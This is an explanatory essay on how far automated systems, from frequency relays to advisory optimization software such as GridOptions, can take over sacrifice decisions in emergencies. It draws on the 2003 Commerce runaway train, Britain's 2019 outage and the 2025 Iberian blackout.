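# Can automated decision systems help with triage-style sacrifice decisions in critical infrastructure emergencies?

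## What a sacrifice decision is and who makes it today

A sacrifice decision is a choice, forced by an emergency, to harm some people or assets in order to prevent a larger harm to others. Such choices arise in critical infrastructure, the power grids, railways, dams and similar systems that a society cannot do without. A grid controller blacks out one district to save the supply of a whole region, or a dam engineer floods farmland to keep the dam from giving way. The choice usually falls to an operator, the person in a control room with authority to act on the system. For decades, automated decision systems have also handled parts of it. The term covers any device or software that selects or carries out an action, from a fixed relay to a model trained on data. Decision-support software predicts outcomes or ranks options but leaves the action to a person. It is still unclear how much of the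 operator's task such tools can take over, and whether they should.

### The runaway cars at Commerce

On 20 June 2003, a string of 31 freight cars, 28 of them carrying lumber, rolled out of a Union Pacific yard at Montclair, east of Los Angeles, with no locomotive attached. One crew had uncoupled its locomotives without setting the handbrakes. A second crew had then released the air brakes before coupling its own locomotive to the other end. The cars weighed 3,881 tons, and the siding sloped down to the main line. The fullest account is the *Railroad Accident Brief* that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted in April 2004.

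At about 11:33 a.m. the second crew's engineer telephoned the dispatcher, reached her voicemail, and then got through on the emergency radio channel. The dispatcher took off her headset to alert the corridor manager, who was in the same office, and so may have missed the crew's report of how many cars were loose. A minute later the cars were on the main line, which runs mostly downhill to Los Angeles. Nobody in the San Bernardino dispatching office knew about the gradient, and they expected the cars to roll to a stop. When the corridor manager asked, some time after 11:40, whether to send a locomotive in pursuit, the chief dispatcher told him to wait, and to reset the yard switch in case the cars came back.

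Police officers in Pomona saw the runaway train at 11:41 and put its speed at more than 60 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail Yard Was Only Shot to Stop Runaway Train*. The officers called the number posted at a level crossing and reached a Union Pacific center in St. Louis, Missouri, which passed the news to San Bernardino. The NTSB's *Update on Union Pacific Rail Accident in Commerce, California* (2003) puts that call at 11:44. A minute later, the railroad warned its track workers to stand clear.

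The dispatchers now had to choose where to send the cars. A branch line left the main track a few miles before Commerce, but it crossed two tracks that Amtrak and Metrolink passenger trains used. A 93-car train whose load included liquefied petroleum gas and chlorine residue stood on No. 2 main track. A switching crew was working on No. 3, with a fuel depot farther along. If the cars stayed on No. 1, they would run on into Los Angeles, toward a rail yard and a Metrolink train somewhere before it. The remaining option was House Track No. 4, a sidetrack in the City of Commerce whose switch had a speed limit of 15 mph.

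At 11:47 the chief dispatcher asked whether Track 4 was empty and was told it was. At 11:50 he chose it, saying, "We're gonna go into Track 4, there's no place else to go." The general superintendent agreed a minute later. The dispatcher later told the NTSB that four tracks lay side by side there, which gave the cars a wide strip of railroad land to derail in. The investigators' timeline of the dispatching office has no speed figure until 11:52, when a track worker guessed "50 or 60" mph. At 11:54 an automatic detector beside the line broadcast a reading of 86 mph, but the leading cars were already well past the detector by then.

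Two minutes later, an employee reportedly warned the chief dispatcher about houses by the eastern end of the sidetrack. The chief dispatcher and the corridor manager replied that they saw no other option. The assistant dispatcher told the corridor manager that he had to "decide right now", in the words of the NTSB's preliminary account. Nobody at Union Pacific had warned the city when the cars reached the switch at 11:58 and 28 of them derailed. Four hit houses, and the wreck destroyed three homes and damaged five more. Thirteen people suffered minor injuries and nobody died.

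When the dispatchers first settled on Track 4, they did not know the gradient, the number of cars, their speed, or the position of the Metrolink train, which they believed was about 2 miles beyond Commerce but was actually about 13 miles away. All of this was knowable. The gradient was a fixed property of the line, and the crew said they had radioed the number of cars. The NTSB calculated a maximum speed of 95 mph from the times at which the cars passed known points on the track, and in principle a program with the same signal data could have made the same calculation while the cars were still rolling.

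Union Pacific at first gave a different account. Three days after the accident, its officials said the dispatchers had thought the cars were moving slowly enough to take the switch without derailing, and had learned otherwise only two or three minutes before the crash, too late to change the route back. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Train's Speed at Issue* that some rail workers and the city's spokesman did not believe this. The NTSB concluded that the managers knew a derailment was likely. Its version is better supported, since it followed ten months of investigation and drew on interviews with the people in the office. If the company was right, nobody in San Bernardino knowingly sacrificed anything while the route could still be changed. The NTSB's conclusion implies that the chief dispatcher knowingly accepted a wreck at Commerce, though he apparently expected it to stay on railroad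 land.

It is harder to say whether he chose badly. Two conductors told the Los Angeles Times that a track towards Santa Fe Springs, four miles earlier, would have put the derailment in a far less populated area. Union Pacific answered that the yard there held hazardous materials and fuel containers. The NTSB did not rule on the point. It traced the accident to the brakes and to the company's failure to enforce its own rules about them. Still, Union Pacific's later changes suggest what had been missing. The company put a chart of the gradients on every dispatcher's desk in San Bernardino, ran drills for runaways, and issued a flowchart of steps that included promptly warning the local emergency services. It also installed devices at Montclair and similar sidings to derail loose cars before they reach the main line, which takes the decision away from the dispatcher.

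### What counts as a sacrifice decision

Choices like this one only partly resemble triage, the medical term people often use for them. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (2025) uses the term for decisions that give medical resources to one patient at the expense of another. The practice began on the battlefield, where its first purpose, according to *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* (2026), was to preserve manpower. In triage, treatment is scarce, and the patients whom doctors pass over have injuries that the doctors did not cause. The families beside Track 4 were uninjured and needed nothing from the railroad until a dispatcher set a switch that directed the cars toward their street. A sacrifice decision moves a harm onto people whom it might otherwise have missed, which makes it harder to justify than a decision about whom to rescue first.

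The border between triage and sacrifice is not sharp. In ex-post triage, doctors stop intensive care for one patient so that a new arrival can have it, which resembles disconnecting a neighborhood that has power. Cutting off electricity customers in a shortage falls somewhere between the two, since supply is scarce and the operator takes it away from someone.

An ordinary emergency shutdown is simpler. When a machine stops itself because a bearing has overheated, its owner loses some production, but no third party is worse off if nobody else depends on the machine at the time. Automating such a stop raises questions about reliability, but not about who should be hurt.

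Four kinds of sacrifice decision come up most often. In load shedding, grid operators deliberately disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In a flood release, dam engineers open the gates and flood land downstream to protect the dam and everyone below it. In a fire-weather power cut, a utility switches off lines in dry, windy conditions to keep them from starting a wildfire. Railway dispatchers sometimes divert a runaway train to choose where the damage happens. Sometimes only property is damaged. According to the Los Angeles Times, railroad staff stopped 14 runaway cars in Pico Rivera in 1990 by parking three locomotives in their path. The wreck damaged seven homes, but nobody was hurt.

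The time available for a decision ranges from seconds to days. When a grid suddenly loses a large power station, its frequency can fall dangerously within seconds, and relays cut customers off before a person could react. A runaway train allows minutes. An electricity shortage in a heat wave or cold spell may build over an afternoon, and a flood may build over hours or days. Fire weather shows up in forecasts several days ahead.

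Of these, load shedding is the one that control rooms prepare for most routinely, and people still order much of it by hand. In the MRO's guide *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 3)*, three grid managers describe two situations that make it necessary. The MRO is one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in North America. In the first situation, a local line or transformer is carrying more than its rating, and a brief outage now avoids damage that could leave people without power for days or weeks. In the second, the whole area is short of supply, and operators can usually rotate the cuts among districts. Rotation may be impossible in a local overload, because only certain customers' demand is causing the problem. It can also fail in an extreme shortage, when operators must cut a great deal at once and protected customers such as hospitals take up too many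 of the remaining circuits.

The operator may also have to impose a definite harm to avoid one that is only possible. The MRO guide describes shedding a small amount of load in advance when the failure of one more component would force a much larger cut. If that component then holds, the customers who lost power will reasonably ask why. On 20 July 2026 the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across 14 states from North Dakota to Louisiana, came close to a decision of this sort. McLaughlin (2026), in *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts*, reported for Reuters that several power plants had tripped offline during record demand and that the operator had declared its level three alert, meaning it was using some or all of its operating reserves. By that evening it had not had to order any blackouts.

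### Time, information and the choice of victims

The burden on the operator has three parts, and a tool that relieves one of them may do nothing for the others.

Shortage of time is the most obvious, though some of it comes from a lack of information. At Commerce, 25 minutes passed between the first radio call and the derailment, and the chief dispatcher picked a track after 17 of them. For about the first ten minutes, his office was waiting for the cars to stop. With a gradient chart on the desk, he might have spent that time clearing a track or getting people out of their houses.

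Too much information can also be a problem, as it tends to be for grid controllers. The information is spread over many screens and applications, and they must rank and connect the pieces themselves before they can decide anything. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers and grid and rail operators, adds that engineers dealing with overloaded lines have little automated help in choosing a remedy and rely largely on experience and simulations they run by hand. Pressure makes this worse. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) draws on crisis research to argue that people under stress misjudge more, attend more selectively and tolerate less complexity. It also warns that support software can add to the overload by sending operators more alerts.

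The person deciding also bears the moral weight of choosing who will be hurt and answering for it afterwards. Better data would not have removed that weight at Commerce. With an accurate speed at 11:40, the chief dispatcher would have known that a derailment was nearly certain, but he would still have had to weigh a switching crew on one track against families beside another. Within a day, a city councilman publicly questioned Union Pacific about its failure to call the city, and employees told reporters that the cars should have gone elsewhere. A company spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, "This is not something you train for," and declined to name the person who had made the decision.

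### Four degrees of delegation

An operator can hand over more or less of such a decision to an automated system. Suppose the San Bernardino office had had a computer system that tracked the runaway. A tool that advises would have shown the chief dispatcher each route, with the speed of the cars, the trains in the way and the houses alongside, and left the choice to him. A tool that acts after approval would have prepared the switch settings for one route and set the switches only if he approved. A tool that acts unless vetoed would have displayed its chosen route with a countdown, and set the switches when the countdown ended if he had not stopped it. A tool that acts alone would have chosen the route and set the switches without his involvement.

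An operator who is alert and has time to think can get the same result whether a tool requires his approval or acts unless he vetoes it. The results can differ when he is busy, unsure or late. If he does not answer, a tool that requires approval leaves the cars on No. 1 track, running on towards Los Angeles, while one that acts unless vetoed sends them to Commerce. Sharma and Pursiainen treat this as the crucial distinction between modes of oversight. They would require approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure, and use tools that act unless vetoed for steady, routine running. They would allow tools to act alone where people are physically too slow, for example to stop a cascade of electrical failures.

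Load shedding does not fit neatly into that scheme. Cutting off customers to stop a cascade has to happen faster than a person can act, so it seems to call for a device that acts alone. It also means choosing who will be harmed, and for crises with such trade-offs Sharma and Pursiainen want political, legal and ethical accountability that automated decision-making cannot supply. They describe a further mode for this, called human-in-command, in which people set the goals, limits and thresholds and the machine works within them. This mode is better understood as work that people do beforehand than as a fifth degree of delegation, since a device that acts alone in the emergency may be following limits that a committee debated for months.

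A higher degree of delegation does not always leave people with less control. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that human control and automation are not opposite ends of one scale, and that good design can often provide plenty of both. The dispatchers at Commerce could operate a switch many miles away only because machinery moved it for them. Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, must act with no time for anyone to intervene, but he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring of them.

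How much of a decision is delegated to a tool also depends little on how sophisticated the tool is. The relays that cut off customers when grid frequency drops are simple devices, and they act alone. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as one of the first AI-based support tools in a transmission control room, only advises. It searches a very large space of possible plans for relieving overloaded lines up to a day ahead, and shows operators the advantages and drawbacks of several. The same researchers want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable in this advisory role before anyone tries a more advanced one.

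## The case for automatic action under rules set in advance

The oldest argument for automating sacrifice decisions comes from protection engineers, who design the devices that disconnect parts of a power grid when something goes wrong. Some emergencies are over before an operator could finish reading the alarm, so people should decide who loses power months or years beforehand, when they can run studies, consult customers and argue about fairness. A device then carries out the decision. No operator has to make the choice during the emergency, and the rule can appear in a published code where anyone can criticize it.

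The device that Union Pacific installed at Montclair to derail loose cars acts automatically under a rule set in advance. The best-established example of this approach is under-frequency load shedding, in which relays cut power to some customers when the grid's frequency falls too low. Elsaadany, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding*, call it the grid's "emergency brake". The case for automatic action is weaker in a shortage that lasts for hours or days, such as the one in Texas in February 2021. It also assumes that people can foresee an emergency well enough to write a good rule for it.

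### Why frequency falls

The generators in conventional power stations rotate in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When one station drops out, customers keep drawing the same power, and for the first moments the other generators supply the difference from the energy stored in their heavy rotors. This slows the rotors, so the frequency falls. The stored energy gives the grid its inertia. Wind and solar plants connect through electronic inverters and provide little inertia, as Bialek (2026) notes in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*.

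The fall has to stop somewhere, because many generators have protection of their own that disconnects them at low frequency, and every generator that goes makes the shortage worse. A standard formula gives the rate at which the frequency starts to fall:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here df/dt is the rate of fall in hertz per second, f0 is the normal frequency, and ΔP is the lost power. S is the combined rating of the generators on the grid. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy in the rotors could supply that full rated output.

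A 50 Hz grid with 30 GW of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds stores 4 × 30 = 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy in its rotors. If the grid loses a 1.5 GW power station, the shortage drains 1.5 gigawatt-seconds from the rotors every second, or 1.25 percent of the stored energy. That energy varies with the square of the rotors' speed, so their speed drops by only half that percentage. The frequency therefore falls by 0.625 percent of 50 Hz, or about 0.31 Hz, each second. It reaches 48.8 Hz in just under 4 seconds, and at that frequency relays in England and Wales begin to cut customers off.

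The simple formula assumes nothing else responds. But turbine governors feed in more power as the frequency drops, and the fuller equation that Elsaadany and colleagues use includes terms for governors and damping. Grid operators also pay for reserves that start automatically, though the quickest conventional kind in Britain has 10 seconds to deliver. The simple formula is a fair guide only to the first few seconds, before most of these responses take effect.

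A grid with less inertia leaves even less time to act. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) puts the inertia constant of the Iberian grid at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds just before its 2025 blackout. With those values, the grid in the example would fall to 48.8 Hz in 2.1 to 2.6 seconds.

### How relays share out the cuts

Each relay measures the frequency of the voltage at its own location. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a relay doesn't need a communication link or instructions from a control room. When the frequency drops below the set value, the relay opens a circuit breaker, and everybody on the lines it feeds loses power.

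A simple relay cannot measure how much power the whole grid is missing, so engineers arrange the cuts in stages. *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a report by the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, which brings together the British government, the energy regulator and the industry, lists nine stages for England and Wales. Relays disconnect 5 percent of demand at 48.80 Hz, another 5 percent at 48.75 Hz and another 10 percent at 48.70 Hz. By the ninth stage, at 47.80 Hz, they have disconnected a total of 60 percent. If an early stage restores the balance, the frequency stops falling and the later relays do not operate. On the example grid, with 30 GW of demand, the first stage would remove 1.5 GW, the missing amount.

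In 2007 a technical panel raised the last stage from 47.0 Hz to 47.8 Hz because it feared that the lower stages would come too late in an extreme event. At the rate in the example, the frequency would fall from the first stage to the last in about three seconds. Packing the stages closer together lowers the risk of cutting off too little demand in time, but it probably raises the risk of cutting off more people than necessary. The panel could take as long as it liked to weigh those two risks, whereas an operator could not reasonably be expected to weigh them in three seconds.

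Planners can protect hospitals and other critical loads by leaving the relay off the feeder that supplies them or by assigning that feeder to a late stage. The British rules required neither in 2019. They asked network companies to spread each stage evenly, as far as practical, among the points where their networks draw power from the national grid. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the energy regulator's investigation, explains that a relay does not work at the level of a single site, so sparing one hospital is generally not feasible. The company would also have to spare the hospital's neighbors and find the same amount of demand elsewhere to make up the 60 percent. Ofgem found that some companies gave much more thought than others to what was in the areas they would cut first.

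### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on a Friday, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. Such strikes are common, and the line was back in service within 20 seconds. But within about one second of the strike, the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station shut down, and a number of small generators on local networks disconnected. In total, the grid lost more than 1,130 MW. Its frequency then fell fast enough to trigger a safety device on other small generators, which disconnected another 350 to 430 MW. The national system operator had arranged reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW.

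Those reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, 25 seconds after the strike, and the frequency began to recover. About half a minute later, a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down too. More small generators dropped out at 49 Hz, and the frequency sank to 48.8 Hz. The first stage of relays then cut off 892 MW of demand, leaving 1.15 million customers without power. Within 200 milliseconds the frequency was rising past 48.8 Hz. It was back at 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes.

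The scheme achieved its main purpose, and Ofgem judged that cutting off customers had become inevitable once so much generation was lost. The emergency lasted more than a minute, far longer than the four seconds in the worked example, but for much of that time the reserves seemed sufficient and nobody had a reason to disconnect anyone. Once the reserves proved insufficient, one control room could hardly have agreed on cuts with six groups of distribution companies in the time that remained.

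After the cuts, the load on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW, because about 550 MW of small generation went offline at the same time. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee thinks the relays most likely disconnected these generators along with the customers around them. If so, 1.15 million customers lost power for about two-fifths of the relief implied by the 892 MW figure. The frequency settings dated from 2007, and by 2018 Britain had about 25 GW of generating capacity on its local networks. Ofgem also found that the relays had disconnected some of the companies under contract to supply emergency reserves.

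News of darkened hospitals and stranded trains made the scheme look worse than it was, since many of these sites had tripped on their own protection. The two investigations together allow a rough separation:

| | Disconnected by the relays | Tripped or switched over by their own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Two | Two |
| Airports | Newcastle | One other |
| Railways | Power for trains on the Wirral line; three London stations; at least two signaling sites | 29 commuter trains; two substations that supply trains |
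| Water | One treatment works | One treatment works |
| Industry | None reported | An oil refinery and a chemical plant |

The signaling entry is uncertain. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee attributes the disruption at two of the eight affected sites to the relays and does not settle whether they caused it at the other six, while Ofgem suggests that the relays may have affected all eight.

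Most of the lasting disruption is in the right-hand column. The commuter trains shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, before any load-shedding relay had operated, and 22 needed a technician to restart them. The railways canceled 371 services outright. The refinery took several weeks to return to full operation. By comparison, the three London stations kept the power supply for their trains, and both hospitals that the relays cut off switched to back-up generators.

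However, the hospitals were safe because they had generators, not because the load-shedding rule protected them. The engineers' argument depends on people having made the hard choices before a relay operates, and in Britain nobody had quite decided whether the rule should protect hospitals. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee found that the industry had no agreed definition of an essential service, so whether a hospital lost power in the first stage depended largely on how engineers had laid out the local network. Ofgem gave the sites most of the responsibility, expecting them to maintain working back-up supplies, but it also expected network companies to consider how to avoid disconnecting critical sites in the early stages. It asked for a review of the whole scheme, including technology that could target less essential customers for disconnection.

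People can also get the settings wrong. One company in Scotland cut off 22 MW of demand at 48.8 Hz, although the rules did not require it to disconnect anyone until 48.5 Hz. Two companies in England reconnected customers before the system operator told them to, because of how they had configured their systems, and agreed to pay £1.5 million. The owners of Hornsea 1 and Little Barford agreed to pay £4.5 million each for their part in the loss of generation. Ofgem did not ask for any payment over which customers were disconnected, because the rules left that choice to the companies.

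### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The relays in Britain were designed for the kind of emergency that occurred there, a sudden shortage of generation. But the blackout that cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal began with voltage that was too high.

Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and any equipment containing coils or capacitors. Motors and heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally, and they can learn little about voltage from a frequency reading.

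In the half hour before the blackout, power on the Iberian grid twice began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, reconnecting lines and reducing exports. This damped the swings but left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. From 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected automatically because the voltage was too high, cutting off 355 MW of wind and solar generation. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage higher and other plants began to trip. About 20 seconds later, the grid lost another 1,655 MW in roughly two seconds.

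The frequency did not drop until then. The load-shedding relays operated in both countries between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last link to the rest of Europe and the system had collapsed.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout of 28 April 2025, and the panel published its conclusions in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), automatic load shedding operated but could not stop the blackout because of the blackout's "overvoltage nature". The panel's diagram of causes also includes the reactive power that the grid could no longer absorb once load had gone. Albustami and Taha (2025), citing the full report in *The Iberian Blackout*, add that the Spanish scheme worked correctly at the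 transmission level and that voltages were already too high in many places before and during the disconnections.

Bialek explains that load shedding made the overvoltage worse, because it disconnected equipment that was absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines. He adds that, according to the investigation, blocking the relays would not have prevented the blackout. The Spanish government had been more cautious in its earlier report, which Enlit World summarized as saying that load shedding may have contributed to the surge. Disconnecting those customers therefore did no good, but they lost little by it, since everyone else on the peninsula lost power within a few seconds.

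The relays worked as designed. Their designers had treated low frequency as a sign that the grid was short of power and needed to disconnect customers, but in Iberia it was a late symptom of a different problem. More inertia would not have made the scheme work either. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that inertia that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends, and the panel's simulations showed that even more would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe.

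None of this supports leaving the decision to a person. Albustami and Taha report that the panel found manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Spain had reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand and could not reconnect the remaining ones in time. Bialek notes that about half of such reactors in France can connect automatically. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel recommended automatic control of reactors and emergency schemes that respond to fast changes in voltage. So even after one automatic rule had failed, the panel's response was largely to recommend more of them. That supports the engineers on speed, but the blackout still counts against them on foresight.

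The procedure for damping the swings, also agreed on in advance, misfired that day too. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from a British energy research center, urges grid operators elsewhere to check their own plans for similar side effects. Some of the Spanish plants that tripped had protection set below the required limits. In Britain, too, devices meant to keep local networks safe had disconnected small generators at the worst moment. A load-shedding rule may be sound by itself and still fail because hundreds of other automatic devices operate in the same few seconds.

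### Relays that adapt to conditions

A conventional relay cuts off the same feeder at the same frequency on a sunny Sunday as on a winter evening. Adaptive schemes use current data to decide how much load to shed, and sometimes where. The simplest is a relay that checks which way power is flowing and leaves a feeder connected if its solar panels are supplying the grid. According to Power Magazine, the panel on the Iberian blackout pointed to such relays as one way to modernize load shedding. They might have saved some of the 550 MW that Britain lost in 2019.

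A more ambitious design uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the power shortage from how fast the frequency is falling. If the frequency on the example grid is falling at 0.31 Hz per second, the grid must be missing 1.5 GW, and the scheme can disconnect that much load at once instead of waiting for successive stages. The estimate depends on accurate inputs. If the true inertia constant that day is 2.5 seconds, the same loss makes the frequency fall at 0.5 Hz per second. A scheme still using a constant of 4 seconds would calculate a shortage of 2.4 GW and disconnect 60 percent more load than necessary.

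Measuring how fast frequency falls is also difficult. Elsaadany and colleagues point out that a reliable figure for the whole grid requires data from every generator over a fast central network, and that noise and large swings in frequency can distort the calculation, especially where inertia is low. A relay can instead estimate the rate from the voltage at its own location. *Theoretical and Experimental Limitations of RoCoF Estimation* (2025) tests such a scheme on a simulated network of 39 nodes, with filters to smooth the signal before the relay acts on it. Smoothing reduces the risk of a false alarm, but it uses up some of the time the scheme was supposed to save.

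Elsaadany and colleagues avoid the problem by doing the calculation before the emergency. Their program periodically updates the relay settings using a model of the grid's current state. It looks for the smallest cuts that would keep the frequency within North American standards if generation fell short by 25 percent, and it limits each stage so that a smaller loss does not cause excessive cuts. In an emergency, the relays still respond to local frequency, so a broken communication link would leave them with slightly old settings rather than none. In simulations of a network with 1,648 nodes, the method met the standards under a range of conditions and did better than both fixed settings and adaptive ones based on a simpler model.

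Some designs also specify where to shed load. In one simulated emergency in *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025), a 60 Hz grid loses generation equal to a quarter of its load. All the candidate locations shed 20 percent of their load just below 59.5 Hz, and three of them shed another 20 percent just below 59.3 Hz. The frequency then stops falling, so the third stage, which contains the more critical loads, keeps its power. This is closer than the British scheme was to a rule that deliberately protects hospitals.

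These schemes would have had little data to work with in either of the two real emergencies. Ofgem found that most British network companies recorded the output of small generators only every half hour, too coarsely to reconstruct what had happened on 9 August, let alone control relays during it. Iberian operators could see little of any installation below 1 MW. The good results so far come from simulated losses of generation, and a program that plans for a shortage of power could repeat the Iberian mistake. Albustami and Taha propose a method to avoid this, though it is still unproven in a control room. It treats load shedding as one more event that may raise the voltage, and computes whether the rise would trip nearby plants before the voltage controls respond. In their tests, which included a simulated 2,000-node grid that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, it flagged every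 event that set off further trips within the time the relays take to act.

Adaptive settings also weaken the moral half of the engineers' argument. With fixed stages, a regulator can look up beforehand which districts will lose power first and object. If a program redraws the list through the day, people have approved only a method of choosing, and quite possibly nobody has looked at the list in force when the frequency drops. A program that minimizes megawatts will also count a megawatt at a nursing home the same as one at a warehouse unless somebody programs it to weigh them differently. But fixed stages are unfair in their own way, because they cut off the same streets first every time, and a scheme that recalculates its settings every hour could at least rotate which streets are cut first.

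## The case for software that advises while a person decides

Relays act alone because an emergency that lasts four seconds leaves no time for a person to decide. Many sacrifice decisions allow minutes or hours, though, and a rule written years earlier may fit the situation badly. For these decisions, several grid operators and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, favor having software search the options and predict the consequences of each, while a person weighs them and decides.

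*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) comes from the research laboratory of RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. It starts with how operators look for a remedy now. They can reroute power by switching lines, change the output of power stations, or limit consumption by a few percent. They rely on experience to choose which of these to simulate, but that experience is becoming less reliable as wind and solar power change the flows on the grid, sometimes within a single year. An operator in a hurry may test three remedies and miss a fourth that would have avoided reducing anyone's supply.

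Marot and colleagues nevertheless reject a fully autonomous grid. They argue that, for now, only people can take responsibility for such a system, coordinate with others who run it and explain their decisions. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) also leave the final choice to a person, noting that an operator may have information the program lacked when it ran. For example, a hospital might have just phoned to say that its generator won't start.

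### From measurements to a list of options

An advisory tool starts with data the control room already collects. A monitoring system gathers voltages, power flows and switch positions from the substations. A second program then fits these readings to a model of the grid to estimate the grid's current state. A tool that plans for tomorrow uses forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine instead.

The tool then generates possible actions, simulates how power would flow after each one, and flags any line that would carry more than its rating. It usually repeats the simulation with one line missing at a time, because operators want the grid to survive the loss of any single component. Engineers call this the N-1 test. The tool discards the actions that fail, scores the rest and displays them.

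*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration that goes through these steps in real time on a simulated grid. The grid has 118 substations and 186 lines, and in theory there are up to 2^532 ways to connect them, too many for any computer to try. When the grid leaves its safe state, a neural network picks out promising switching actions, and the program searches for sequences of them that would relieve the overload. It runs the N-1 test on the results and shows the operator a set of actions to choose from.

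### Choosing which feeders to cut

Rerouting power harms nobody, so operators try it first. If it isn't enough, somebody has to lose power, and the search becomes a choice among feeders, the distribution lines that each serve a group of customers. In its simplest form the problem is:

minimize w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

subject to p1x1 + p2x2 + … + pnxn ≥ P, with the network staying within its limits

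Here xi is 1 if the operator cuts feeder i and 0 if not. The harm weight wi represents how bad it would be to cut that feeder, pi is the power it carries, and P is the amount of load to shed.

Suppose the target is 100 MW and there are five feeders. Feeder A carries 60 MW and has a weight of 9. B carries 50 MW with a weight of 5, C carries 40 MW with a weight of 3, D carries 30 MW with a weight of 6, and E carries 20 MW with a weight of 2. Six combinations reach the target without including a feeder they could do without:

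| Feeders cut | Load shed (MW) | Total harm | Total harm if C's weight is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, E | 110 | 10 | 15 |
| A, C | 100 | 12 | 17 |
| B, D, E | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| A, B | 110 | 14 | 14 |
| B, C, D | 120 | 14 | 19 |
| A, D, E | 110 | 17 | 17 |

The best set is B, C and E, with a harm of 10, even though it sheds 10 MW more than necessary. Then someone finds a clinic on feeder C and raises the feeder's weight from 3 to 8. The best set becomes B, D and E, with a harm of 13.

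An operator working by hand might reasonably cut the feeders with the least harm per megawatt first. With the original weights, this shortcut finds the best set. With C's weight at 8, an operator using it would cut B and E and then A, for a harm of 16. Reconnecting E, which no longer needs to be cut, lowers the harm to 14, still worse than the best answer. The number of combinations grows from 32 with five feeders to more than a trillion with 40, but optimization programs can usually solve such problems without checking them all.

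Network limits can also change the answer. Cutting load raises the voltage nearby, which did damage in Spain. If cutting B and E together would push the voltage too high at one substation, the program has to rule out the set B, C and E. With the original weights, the best remaining set is A and C, with a harm of 12.

The program's answer is only as good as the weights, and choosing them is harder than minimizing the sum. If nobody had entered the clinic into the system, the program would still have put B, C and E at the top of the list. But a good display can make the judgment easier. In this example the best set changes when C's weight passes 6, so the operator doesn't need to decide whether the clinic deserves a 7 or a 20, only whether cutting off its feeder is worse than cutting off D, which has a weight of 6. A person can answer that question under pressure and explain the answer afterwards.

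### GridOptions in the Dutch control room

GridOptions has the best record of practical use among advisory tools. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, developed it with a software company and Delft University of Technology to relieve congestion, the industry's term for overloaded lines. The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where capacity is short.

TenneT's operators check the next day's grid the evening before. Viebahn and colleagues designed a search for that check that may take about an hour. It first runs a fast, simplified power-flow calculation, including the N-1 test, for every permitted substation arrangement at each time of day. It keeps the arrangements that stay safe for longest, then joins them into plans for the whole day. Each plan's penalty score is a weighted sum of five quantities: the loading of the lines in normal operation, their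 loading after a failure, how often the arrangement changes, how many substations are split, and how much switching each change requires.

This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the feeder problem, but nobody has to settle on one set of weights. The program draws many sets at random, finds the best plans for each, groups similar plans, and keeps 20 to 30 that differ in their strengths and in the substations they use. The operators' usual simulator recalculates these in full, and a dashboard shows the loading of the lines through the day, with warnings in yellow and red. The same technique would show our operator both B, C, E and B, D, E, and leave the decision about the clinic to the operator. However, it suits engineering aims better than harms to people, because randomly drawn weights would sometimes rank a hospital below a car park, and plans based on those weights should not be on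 the list.

In early results reported by its developers, GridOptions often finds simple plans that reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, and its plans are significantly better than those operators often consider. The developers also found that the full search took too long for daily use, and that a fresh set of unfamiliar plans every day could overload operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before they apply it. The first deployment therefore uses a fixed shortlist. The software tests the listed plans against the new forecast each day, and the developers revise the list with the operators perhaps once a month. The most advanced advisory tool in service thus still relies on people agreeing beforehand about what it may suggest, much as protection engineers do with their relays.

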